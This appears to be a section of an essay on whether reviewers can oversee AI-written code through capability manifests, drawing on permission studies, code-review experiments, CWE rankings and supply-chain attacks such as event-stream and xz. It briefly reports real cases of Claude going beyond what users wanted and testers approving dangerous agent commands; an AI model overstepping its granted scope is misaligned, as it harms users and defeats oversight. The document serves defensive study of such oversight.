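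These methods work well together. A company could write the first manifest from the task, have the agent work within it, have a person decide on any request for more capabilities, and use a tool to remove unused entries before each release. That person should see what the company originally asked for as well as the agent's explanation.

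## Whether reviewers notice and understand capability requests

Even a sound and tight manifest does little good if the person approving it skims it or misreads a line. Evidence on how well people notice and understand capability requests comes mostly from phone users approving apps and developers approving the actions of AI agents.

### The Android permission screen

Android used to show an app's permissions on one screen just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online about these screens, then observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory.

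In the survey, 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, the researchers asked people to find and install a coupon app, without mentioning permissions. Of the 24 people whose behavior they could classify, four (also 17%) looked at the permissions list. Ten knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of those said they used to read it. The other ten had never noticed it.

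Survey respondents also took a short multiple-choice quiz on what three permissions allowed, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. An answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. But some of the mistakes would matter to someone reading a manifest. Of the 109 people asked about "full Internet access", 12 correctly answered that it let an app both send information to its server and load advertisements. In the laboratory study, participants correctly explained an average of 39% of the permissions of an app they already used.

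Participants found it especially hard to work out what an app could *not* do. The researchers asked each of the 25 whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine answered correctly. Of the 21 whose app lacked that permission, 11 thought it could send messages anyway. One of the 11 had some Android programming experience and guessed that other permissions on the list covered texting. Readers can tell from a list that an app can't do something only if they know that a separate permission for it exists, and Android had more than 100 permissions. The exporter's three lines would reassure only a reviewer who knows that starting another program would require a fourth line. A review tool could help by stating important limits, such as "cannot start other programs".

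Felt and colleagues concluded that Android's system was "neither a total success nor a complete failure". They saw some success because five of the 25 participants had looked at permissions at some point and could explain at least 70% of those on their own app. Two of the five had canceled an installation because of permissions. The researchers suggested that a minority of users like these might protect the rest by writing reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

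When an app has a million users, a few informed ones can be enough to warn the rest. The exporter may have only one reviewer, so the company would have to make sure that this person is among the few who notice and understand capability requests.

### Asking at the moment of use

The installation screen gave people little context, because they hadn't yet used the app and couldn't see what each permission was for. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what might happen if phones requested permission later. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded every time an app used a permission. At the end, they showed participants screenshots from some of those moments and asked whether they would have blocked the request.

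Participants would have blocked 35% of these requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the data had nothing to do with the app's purpose. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location. So people with little technical knowledge could make reasonable judgments when they knew which app had requested the data and what they had been doing at the time.

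But asking every time was impractical, because apps obtained locations, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text message, about 213 times an hour per person. Three-quarters of all permission use happened when the user had no sign that the app was running. Wijesekera and colleagues also objected to asking only the first time, as iPhones did, because someone who lets an app read their location while using it may not expect it to keep doing so later. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a compromise in which the phone learns to recognize when circumstances have changed and asks again only then.

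Android 6.0 began asking users for a permission the first time an app needed it. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks on their own phones, questioning them right after many of their decisions. Participants granted 84% of requests, and about half of them refused at least one. When they granted a permission, the most common reason, given 68% of the time, was that they wanted a feature that needed it. Only 10% of the time, they said they had agreed partly to make the screen go away. When they refused, the most common reason was that the app shouldn't need the permission.

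This looks much better than the installation screen, although the study measured participants' reasons for their decisions, not whether the decisions were right. Participants still misjudged what they had allowed. Right after granting a permission, they minded the app having it 10% of the time. At the end of the study, the researchers described to participants specific consequences of permissions they had already granted, such as an app with storage access being able to see their photos. In 29% of those cases, participants were not at all comfortable.

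The exporter runs at night, when nobody is available to answer a prompt at the moment of use. A review tool could supply some of the same context by showing, beside the network line, the function that posts the totals and the sentence in the company's request that called for it. It could also describe consequences, as the final survey did. "Can send the contents of any invoice to the accounting system" would be more informative to a reviewer than "network access: one host". But a capability diff, like the iPhone prompt, requests approval for each host only once, even if a later version sends different data there.

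### Engineers also approve by habit

The Android comprehension scores come from phone users, so they probably greatly underestimate how well developers would understand a manifest. A developer knows what an environment variable is and why starting a shell is dangerous. The findings about attention are harder to dismiss on these grounds.

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would replace most of these prompts by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

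A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The results were:

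| | Blocked the dangerous command | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated classifier | 937 | 89% |
| Classifier only | 800 | 76% |
| Testers only | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify a change that makes it more convenient to use, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed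 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic cautioned in that post that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Even if the true catch rate for human reviewers is several times 13.6%, they would still miss many obviously dangerous commands.

Users' settings suggest the same habit. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

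Independent surveys also show that developers often approve without looking closely, though these surveys rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to report approving actions this way (70%, against 43% of the rest), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

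The type of action did matter somewhat. In the same survey, 36% often approved internet or tool access without close review, but only 21% did so for secrets and other sensitive files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 107 practitioners. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. But 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If practitioners act as they reported, a reviewer would be more likely to stop at a line allowing the exporter to delete invoices than at one adding a second host, even though a second host is how a program would leak the invoices.

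### How often people find flaws by reading code

The baseline for human review of manifests is human review of code, which is also unreliable. The clearest figures on code review come from two controlled experiments that predate AI agents, in which developers reviewed a change to a Java program containing planted security flaws.

The first study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), gave 146 developers about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. For the other 66, it accepted negative numbers that would benefit the user, like the purse without its checks. The second study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), gave 150 developers a change with two flaws. One put sensitive data in an error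 message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. Some reviewers got no special instructions, while the rest were told to look for security problems.

| Flaw | Told to look for security problems? | Reviewers | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 80 | 65% |
| Negative numbers | No | 66 | 21% |
| Sensitive data in an error message | No | 33 | 3% |
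| Sensitive data in an error message | Yes | 117 | 46% |
| Weak password protection | No | 33 | 21% |
| Weak password protection | Yes | 117 | 62% |

Reviewers did well without help only on SQL injection, a standard textbook example. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again, but 60 of the 146 still never found it.

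In the 2022 study, telling people to think about security made a large difference, but also giving them a security checklist had no measurable further effect, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the change under review. If reviewers do better with a manifest, that might be mainly because it reminds them about security, which one sentence of instructions could also do for people reading code.

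AI-written code may be harder to review. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that language models produce faulty code that looks plausible, and that people tend to check automated advice less carefully than they should. Few studies have measured this directly. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 participants missed both flaws researchers had planted in code supplied by an AI assistant, but the sample is tiny. A newer controlled experiment, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), had people compare security fixes written by AI and told some of them that a person had written the one they chose. It was designed to measure prejudice against AI, so it doesn't show whether AI-written code is harder to review.

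Code reviewers also seem to become less attentive with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% less in comments on the code. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. Improvements in the agents' code might justify some of the extra approvals, but the pattern also fits reviewers who have stopped looking closely.

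These rates can make code review look easy to beat, but a manifest doesn't show every problem. Suppose that *v* is the share of harmful changes that are visible in the manifest, *m* is the chance that a reviewer catches a visible one, and *c* is the chance that someone reading the code catches any harmful change. Approving manifests without reading code catches more only if:

v × m > c

If half of harmful changes were visible in the manifest, manifest reviewers would have to catch 42% of those to match code reviewers who find 21% of all flaws, and 92% to match those who find 46%. Nobody has good estimates of *v* or *m* for AI-written programs. The experiments may also give the wrong value for *c*. None of the four flaws they tested needed a new capability, so a manifest would have revealed none of them, and people reading code might notice an unexplained connection to a strange server more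 often than they notice the use of MD5.

Manifests have the advantage of being quick to review. A person might review the exporter's three lines in a minute or two, and could do that for every program. Code review can't catch problems in changes that nobody reads, and people now read a smaller share of changes.

### Many small requests or one list

Most of the discouraging evidence about developers comes from small prompts that interrupt other work. A manifest would be a single request, and reading it would be the reviewer's task. Supporters of the proposal can therefore reasonably argue that Claude Code's 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a manifest.

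Frequent prompts do wear people down. Anthropic's testers got worse as they saw more prompts, and a third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in their sessions the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Prompting them less often might have kept them near that rate, but it wouldn't have made them good at catching dangerous commands.

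Part of the remaining difficulty may be how little the prompts show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line command, which gives less information than a plan or a preview of changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. A manifest would be much clearer here because it would list the folders and hosts the script could use, however the script was written.

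Whether people read a single list carefully is less certain. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which is encouraging because a plan is also a single request covering a whole piece of work. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate shows that they engage with plans, not that they would spot a dangerous one. Android's installation screen was also a single list, and five out of six people ignored it. They saw such lists for about 90% of the apps they installed, and cared more about getting the app than reading about it. A developer waiting to release the exporter could feel the same way.

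An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, comes closest to a direct test. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated model to review them, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The advance policies blocked less overreach than either other method. The participants who wrote them had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions.

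This result counts against the idea that deciding in advance is automatically safer. But writing a general policy for a whole day is harder than judging a finished list for one program with a known purpose, and the exporter runs at night, when "ask" isn't an option. There is good evidence for asking people less often, but only weak evidence that they would judge one consolidated manifest well.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

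No published experiment appears to compare people who review manifests with people who review the code itself. Running one wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could recruit working developers and give each one 40 small AI-written programs, the original request for each program, and two hours to decide which to approve. Most of the programs would be harmless. A few would have a problem visible in the manifest, such as a second network host or access to the payroll folder. A few others would have a problem the manifest doesn't show, such as counting every invoice twice.

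The researchers would assign each developer at random to one of four groups:

- The first would get only the code, with instructions to look for security problems.
- The second would get only the manifests.
- The third would get the same capabilities as the second, but as separate prompts.
- The fourth would get the manifests and could open the code behind any line that looked wrong.

Comparing the second group with the third would show whether one list works better than many prompts when the information is the same. The first group's instructions matter because a simple reminder accounted for so much of the improvement in the 2022 experiment. All four groups should have the same two hours, since the proposal is mainly meant to save reviewers time. The people reading code probably wouldn't finish, and any program they didn't reach should count as unreviewed.

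Reviewers would have to explain each rejection, so that rejecting a bad program for an irrelevant reason wouldn't count as catching the problem. The researchers should also count how many harmless programs each group rejects, and put problems both early and late in the session to see whether reviewers' attention fades. Some manifests should have three lines and others a hundred.

The number of participants needed is manageable. Suppose code reviewers catch 46% of the problems, as in the 2022 experiment, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If each developer's result on one flawed program counts, the standard formula gives:

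n ≈ 7.85 × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.20² ≈ 93 people per group

Four groups would need about 370 developers, roughly a third as many people as Anthropic hired for its test.

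## Harm done with capabilities that were granted

Approving the exporter's manifest means approving its access to three resources, whatever the exporter does with them. The TypeScript below has three serious faults, but every line stays within the Deno permission set shown earlier:

```ts
const invoices = await readInvoices("./invoices");
await Deno.writeTextFile("./summary.csv", "");

let total = 0;
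for (const invoice of invoices) total += invoice.amount;

await fetch("https://accounting.internal/totals", {
  method: "POST",
  body: JSON.stringify({ total, invoices }),
});
await Deno.writeTextFile("./summary.csv", `total,${total}\n`);
```

The total is wrong because the loop also adds canceled invoices. The second line empties the summary file before `fetch` runs, so if the accounting system is down that night, `fetch` fails, the program stops, and yesterday's summary is lost. The request also contains every invoice in full, including any customer names and bank details, so anyone who can read the accounting system's records may now see them.

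Deno would allow all of this, whether the AI agent made mistakes or an attacker planted the faults. A manifest limits which resources code may use, but usually not what the code writes or sends, in what order, how often or on whose behalf.

### Sorting the most dangerous weaknesses

A standard list of software flaws gives a rough idea of how much harm is done with granted capabilities. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs such flaws, ranks them every year. Its latest ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), draws on 39,080 vulnerability records.

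MITRE doesn't consider manifests in its ranking, so the sorting below is original analysis, and another analyst could reasonably move several entries. It assumes a web application with many users, a manifest as narrow as the exporter's, and a sandbox outside the application's own process. A manifest *exposes* a weakness if the weakness depends on a capability that would stand out in the manifest. It *contains* a weakness if the manifest would look normal but the sandbox would limit what an attacker could reach. It *misses* all other weaknesses.

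| Group | Weaknesses, with MITRE's rank | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed (3) | Operating-system command injection (9), code injection (10), other command injection (23) | 29 |
| Contained (9) | Out-of-bounds write (5), path traversal (6), use after free (7), three kinds of buffer overflow (11, 14, 16), upload of dangerous files (12), unsafe deserialization (15), server-side request forgery (22) | 61 |
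| Missed (13) | Cross-site scripting (1), SQL injection (2), cross-site request forgery (3), missing authorization (4), out-of-bounds read (8), null pointer use (13), incorrect authorization (17), poor input validation (18), poor access control (19), exposure of sensitive information (20), missing authentication (21), authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (24), unlimited use of resources (25) | 33 |

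The last column adds up MITRE's counts of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to a US government catalog.

**Exposed.** Command injection generally needs a program that can start other programs, and code injection needs a program that can run text as code. If the manifest lists neither ability, these attacks fail. If it lists one, the reviewer knows where to look but not whether the flaw exists. Deno has no permission for running text as code, so under Deno code injection would belong in the second group. Containment can still work well against code injection. Cornelissen and Balliu ran 24 code injection exploits against NodeShield, and it caught 21, because they tried to use files or start programs when the vulnerable package had no permission to do so. In the other three, the package already had the capability the attacker wanted.

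Some memory errors, such as buffer overflows, can let an attacker take over a program. Path traversal makes a program open a file outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery makes it contact a machine of the attacker's choice. In each case the attacker gets at most what the manifest permits, though that could still be disastrous if the program is allowed to read the customer database.

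Nearly half of the weaknesses that this kind of review misses concern which user is making a request. If a web application doesn't check whether a user may see an invoice, it can show the invoice to the wrong person by reading a permitted file and sending it over a permitted connection. The manifest covers what the application may do, which is the same for all its users. SQL injection misuses a database that the program is allowed to use. Cross-site scripting does its damage in another user's browser, outside the sandbox. Out-of-bounds reads can reveal data that the program already holds in memory. The remaining flaws mostly crash a program, exhaust its resources or make it accept bad values, such as the negative amounts in the purse example.

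So a manifest would miss 13 of the 25 weaknesses, including the top four. This count is crude because MITRE's categories overlap. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), four entries could not appear in earlier years because of how MITRE grouped the data. Three of them are the buffer overflows in the second group.

Manifests help more with flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of 123 such flaws, 90 (73%) are of kinds that a manifest would expose or contain. But many of the memory errors among them are probably in browsers and operating systems, which an application's manifest doesn't confine.

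The sorting also gives a rough value for *v*, the share of harmful changes visible in the manifest. If all 25 kinds were equally common, *v* would be 3/25, or 12%. Even a perfect reviewer of manifests would then catch a smaller share of flaws than the 21% that code reviewers found in the harder of the two 2021 tests. Most of a manifest's value against accidental flaws therefore comes from enforcement, which works even if the reviewer notices nothing.

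*ZTDJAVA* (Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split among 118 serious vulnerabilities in popular Java libraries. Of these, 55 (47%) could give an attacker access to files, the network or the command shell. The other 63 involved problems such as missing access checks and exhausted memory. The close match with the sorting above is partly luck, since Java rules out most memory errors.

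Amusuo and colleagues cite a study of malicious libraries in which 97% of the attackers' goals were tampering with files, stealing data or running commands. All of these need capabilities, so manifests should work better against malicious code than against mistakes.

### Four supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches a program through the outside code it uses. Four well-known cases show what a manifest might have done. Log4Shell was an accidental flaw that attackers exploited, and the other three involved malicious code.

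| Case | Would a capability diff have looked unusual? | Would enforcement have stopped the harm? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Slightly | Yes | Each package has its own limits, even in build tools |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | No | Probably, for the worst attacks | The program may contact only a few named hosts |
| xz, 2024 | Probably not | Only with unusual isolation | The library can't touch the memory of the program using it |
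| npm worm, 2025 | Probably | Mostly | Limits apply during installation |

The JavaScript package **event-stream** had about two million downloads a week. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how its author handed it over to a volunteer, who made some harmless changes and then added a dependency called flatmap-stream. A later version of that dependency contained encrypted code that would unlock only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the code altered a barcode library in the wallet. On users' devices, the altered library stole the keys to accounts with large balances and sent them to an outside server. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) confirms that released versions of Copay contained the code. The first clue was a warning that some code was using an outdated encryption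 function.

Cornelissen and Balliu replayed the attack. The capability diff showed one new package with access to system information, which a busy reviewer might well have approved. The encryption had hidden the code's use of files, the network and cryptographic functions from the analysis. NodeShield still blocked the code when it tried to use them, because nobody had granted the package those capabilities.

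Limits on the whole program would have been less reliable, because Copay's build tools had to write files and the wallet had to read keys and use the network. Arvanitis and colleagues are unsure whether a sandbox around the whole application would have helped. A narrow list of permitted hosts in the wallet should have blocked the attacker's server.

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events. If an attacker got a particular string into a log entry, for example by typing it into a login form, Log4j would contact a server named in the string and could run code from that server. The feature had been in Log4j for years when attackers began using it in 2021, so a diff from that time would not have shown it.

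A reviewer reading Log4j's complete list of capabilities might have noticed something unusual. When Google introduced Capslock, it used Log4j as an example and wrote that nobody would expect a logging library to need remote code execution. But Log4j could also send log entries to other machines, which is normal for a logging library, so a reviewer could easily have approved a broad network permission.

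With a host list like the exporter's, the program could not have fetched code from the attacker's server. This assumes the program needed to contact only a few known hosts, unlike a web browser or a search engine. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites studies showing that attackers kept exploiting the flaw from 2021 to 2025, so protection that doesn't depend on users installing updates promptly would have been valuable.

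An attacker spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, a set of compression tools, and became a maintainer too. The attacker then hid a back door in files that looked like test data, and a build script inserted it into the finished xz library. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly, so the back door would have let the attacker run commands on those machines with full control.

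A tool that analyzed only the source code would have missed the xz backdoor, because the harmful part was already compiled. The login program it targeted also had every capability the attacker needed. A library that compresses data needs no access to files or the network, so its manifest should ideally be empty. But an ordinary native library shares memory with the program that loads it, so an empty manifest wouldn't have prevented this one from changing the login program's behavior. Running the library as a separate WebAssembly component would have. The attacker had also slipped a stray dot into a build check, which turned off the xz command-line tool's own sandbox in some builds. A company should therefore not let the code's author, whether a stranger or an AI agent, control how capability limits are enforced.

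The npm worm Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its second wave, in November 2025, infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total.

The worm ran from a script that npm executes during installation, before the program itself starts. A new script that reads credentials, starts programs and uses the network would have looked strange in most of those packages, but somebody would have had to see the diff before installing the update. The exporter's manifest would not have helped, because Deno's or WASI's limits on the exporter don't apply to a separate npm installation. Malicious npm packages usually attack during installation, as did 1,594 of the 1,635 that Cornelissen and Balliu sorted by when they attacked.

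Two features of the worm show the danger of partial limits. It sent the stolen credentials to public repositories it created on GitHub. Many developers' machines need to contact GitHub, so a list of allowed hosts that included it could have let the credentials through. The worm also tried to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, so a sandbox that blocked the network but allowed writing to the home folder might have set off that destruction.

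These cases suggest that a manifest works best when an attacker needs a capability the package never had. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) reports that automatically inferred limits would have stopped at least nine of ten past npm attacks, but notes that an attacker would then need a package that already holds the right capabilities. This happened in the node-ipc attack, the only one of 67 that NodeShield missed. The harmless version of node-ipc, a package for communication between programs, already used files and the network, and the malicious update needed nothing else. For packages that were malicious from the start, NodeShield's good score also depends largely on the assumption that someone reviewed their capabilities and refused the suspicious ones.

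### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Stealing a secret usually takes two capabilities, one to read it and one to send it out, and each may have a sensible purpose. Suppose the exporter gets permission in March to read environment variables, because its settings are stored there. In June it gets permission to contact a website for exchange rates. It can then send any password in those variables to that website, but the June diff shows only the new host.

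A reviewer would therefore have to consider every new line together with the old ones. A manifest with *n* lines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the exporter's three lines make 3 pairs, but 20 lines would make 190. This is another reason for a review tool to describe consequences, such as "passwords can now reach the exchange-rate website".

Packages can also combine their capabilities. If one package is allowed to read files and another is allowed to use the network, the first can pass data to the second. Cornelissen and Balliu therefore keep two lists for each package. NodeShield enforces the shorter list, which contains only the capabilities the package's own code needs. The reviewer sees the longer list, which also includes the capabilities of its dependencies. If the malicious code in the event-stream case had not been encrypted, the longer list would have shown that a small tool for listing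 running programs had gained network access.

A longer list of declared capabilities shows that a leak is possible, but not whether one occurs. A sandbox that checks one operation at a time doesn't show this either. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* notes that an agent may read a secret in one step and send it out in another, with permission for both.

*Information-flow rules* address this by following the data. The system attaches labels to sensitive data, and anything calculated from the data inherits them. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, then:

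L(a + b) = L(a) ∪ L(b)

The company could label the payroll data "payroll" and forbid anything with that label from reaching the network. The program could then hold the capabilities to read payroll data and use the network without being able to combine them to leak the data. The system also has to follow indirect flows, because a program can reveal something about a salary without copying it, for example by posting 1 if the salary is above a certain amount and 0 otherwise.

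The strictest version of the rule is called *noninterference*. It requires that changing the secret never changes what outsiders can see. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and the same public input x:

output(s₁, x) = output(s₂, x)

The exporter can't meet this standard if its invoices are secret, because the total depends on them. As with TACIT's wrapped data, somebody has to write an exception for the total, and a reviewer has to judge whether that exception is safe.

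Tracking can also slow programs down. Ferreira and colleagues considered it for npm but rejected it because analyzing JavaScript in advance was too imprecise, and tracking labels while programs ran often made them 40 to 100 times slower. A language such as Scala can avoid the slowdown by checking the flow before the program runs, but the code has to be written in that language. In either case, the rules control where data goes, so they wouldn't have revealed that the exporter's total included canceled invoices.

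### How much detail a manifest can hold

Supporters of manifests have a good reply to much of this. A harm is invisible only because the capability is too broad, so the company can replace it with a narrower one. For the exporter's connection to the accounting system, the choices might be:

| Capability | Additional harm it prevents |
|---|---|
| Contact the accounting host | Sending invoices to a stranger's server |
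| Post one total a day | Sending whole invoices to the accounting system, or posting twice |
| Post one total a day, below a set limit | Wildly high totals |
| Post the sum of today's invoices, counting each once and leaving out canceled ones | Most wrong totals |

The same approach works for the summary. Permission to create one new file a day, without changing old ones, would have protected yesterday's summary, and it is just as easy to read as the original line.

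In Amusuo and colleagues' results, the extra detail is most useful for files and the network. In 20 of those 25 cases, the library needed that kind of access, so only a rule about particular files or hosts could have helped. Of the 36 vulnerabilities that gave attackers access to the command shell, 27 were in libraries that had no use for it, so a simple ban would have been enough.

But the last row of the table is a *specification*, which states what the program should compute rather than what the code may touch. A reviewer has to ask whether "today" means the date on the invoice or the day it arrived, and what happens to refunds and foreign currencies. Enforcing that row would also require trusted code to add up the invoices itself, which would make the exporter almost unnecessary.

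A manifest can become too long to read long before that point. NodeShield has only seven kinds of capability, yet its average list had 64 entries across 78 dependencies. In one web server project, dependency changes added an average of 13 entries to review. If each entry also named folders and hosts, the lists would be several times longer. Ferreira and colleagues used only four permissions, partly because finer ones would have made the system more complex.

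Java's Security Manager let developers write very detailed rules about what a program could access. Java's maintainers deprecated it in 2021 because few people used it. Amusuo and colleagues report that its low use was blamed on brittle permissions, a difficult programming model and poor performance. AI could write such rules quickly, but a person would still have to understand them.

The second row of the exporter's table is probably the best choice. It prevents a serious leak, takes a few seconds to read, and needs only a small piece of trusted code. Beyond that, checking the program's behavior by other means makes more sense than putting more of it into the manifest.

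### What tests, contracts and proofs add

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If the invoices are for 100, 250 and 50, and the last is canceled, the total should be 350, but the faulty exporter would report 400. Another test could simulate a failure of the accounting system and reveal the empty summary. Such tests take little effort and are easy for a reviewer to understand, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. They are also weak against code that hides its behavior. Event-stream's payload ran only in very specific circumstances, so Arvanitis and colleagues think that monitoring during test runs would almost certainly have missed it.

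A *contract* is a condition that the code must always satisfy, such as "the total never exceeds the sum of the invoices that are not canceled". The program can check it every night, including December 31 and other days that nobody tested. The check should run before the exporter posts the total, because a failure afterward doesn't undo the posting.

A *proof* shows that a condition holds for every possible input, but the condition may not capture everything the code should do. Randall, in *Introducing Onus*, gives the example of a sorting function whose only requirement is that its result be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. An exporter that posted zero every night would also satisfy the contract above. Better conditions would fix both, but someone has to notice that they are missing. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* relies on types partly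 because full specifications are often unavailable or impractical.

Onus is a new programming language that combines capabilities with contracts for AI-written code. The AI may rewrite a function, but it needs a person's approval to widen the function's permissions or weaken its contracts. The compiler records which conditions it has proved, which it assumes, and which the program checks as it runs. In one example, a shop's checkout can safely repeat a payment request only if the payment company ignores duplicates. The compiler can't prove that, so the reviewer sees it listed as an assumption. The exporter would need a similar entry if it sent a total again after a lost connection.

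Manifests remain useful alongside these methods because they exclude actions nobody thought to specify. Few people would write a test to confirm that an invoice exporter doesn't open the payroll folder, and a proof that the total is correct doesn't rule out a second copy of the invoices going somewhere else. The manifest excludes all such actions by limiting the exporter to three resources, and tests and contracts check what it does with them.

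Randall also proposes a way to find gaps in a specification. The developer deletes a function's code and has the AI rewrite it from the declared permissions and contracts alone. If the new version meets all of them but people still reject it, they have found a requirement that nobody wrote down. For the exporter, that might be the rule about canceled invoices. The method can miss a gap, because both versions may share the same mistake. Randall has written the Onus compiler in Onus but has not yet built the review tool. He treats the idea that contracts will be easier to review than code as a hypothesis to test.

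## Using the manifest to decide which code to read

In the weak form of the proposal, the manifest doesn't have to reveal every harm. It has to help a team decide where to spend its limited reading time, while a sandbox keeps all the code, read or unread, within its approved capabilities. For each change, the procedure would be:

1. A tool infers the capabilities that each package uses, and the build fails if the code uses one that the manifest doesn't list.
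2. The tool compares the manifest and the inferred list with the versions that a person last approved.
3. If neither list has grown, and the change doesn't touch a short list of sensitive code, it merges once its tests pass.
4. Otherwise a reviewer gets the new entries, the call path to each one and the original request, and reads the code behind them.
5. Each week, somebody reads a few randomly chosen changes that merged unread.

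The weekly sample guards against routing mistakes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a system may misjudge a risky change as safe and skip rigorous review, and suggests reviewing the routing decisions themselves.

The comparison has to treat each package separately. When Cesarano and colleagues planted malicious code in Go packages, separate limits for each package caught it in 98% of 3,265 tests. A single set of limits for the whole program caught it in 32%, because the malicious code could use any capability that some other package already needed.

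For a Go program, git-pkgs' tool can also report when a new function reaches a capability that its package already has. For example, it would report a second function in the exporter that contacts the accounting system. This setting makes the stored list much larger and causes it to change more often, so a team would probably use it only for its most sensitive programs.

For library updates, a team can compare what the old and new versions do when they run. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, describe a tool that finds the library functions a program refers to, has an AI model write short scripts that call them, and runs both versions in a sandbox. If F(P, A) is the set of capabilities the tool observes when it calls the functions of library version P that program A uses, the diff is:

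Δ = F(P_new, A) \ F(P_old, A)

The researchers tried the tool on malicious releases from four real attacks and on 100 harmless packages. It flagged all four malicious releases and none of the harmless packages, but its verdict on LiteLLM, a library for connecting to AI models, depended on how a program used the library. A program that used LiteLLM's proxy server got a warning, while one that used only the client functions got a clean result because it never reached the malicious code. That result would no longer hold once the second program began using the proxy. One of the other warnings was weaker than it looked, because two of the three suspicious addresses behind it belonged to the sandbox.

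### Code that people always read

Some code needs review even when the manifest stays the same. The clearest case is a wrapper that limits a strong capability, such as the object that posts one total a day. A mistake in its few lines would give every program that uses it more power than the manifest suggests, and a diff of the manifest would not show the mistake.

Ferreira and colleagues' permission system for npm has a similar gap. It stops a package from importing a module that needs more permissions than the package has, but not from receiving one from another package. They accept that people may still need to inspect packages with strong permissions to make sure they don't pass them on.

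People should also read code that can take actions that can't be undone, such as paying money, sending email or deleting the only copy of a file. In the exporter, this means the line that replaces yesterday's summary and, if the accounting system pays the total automatically, the function that posts it. If the exporter wrote a new summary file each day, people would no longer need to read that line, and making this change is less work than reading the line after every change.

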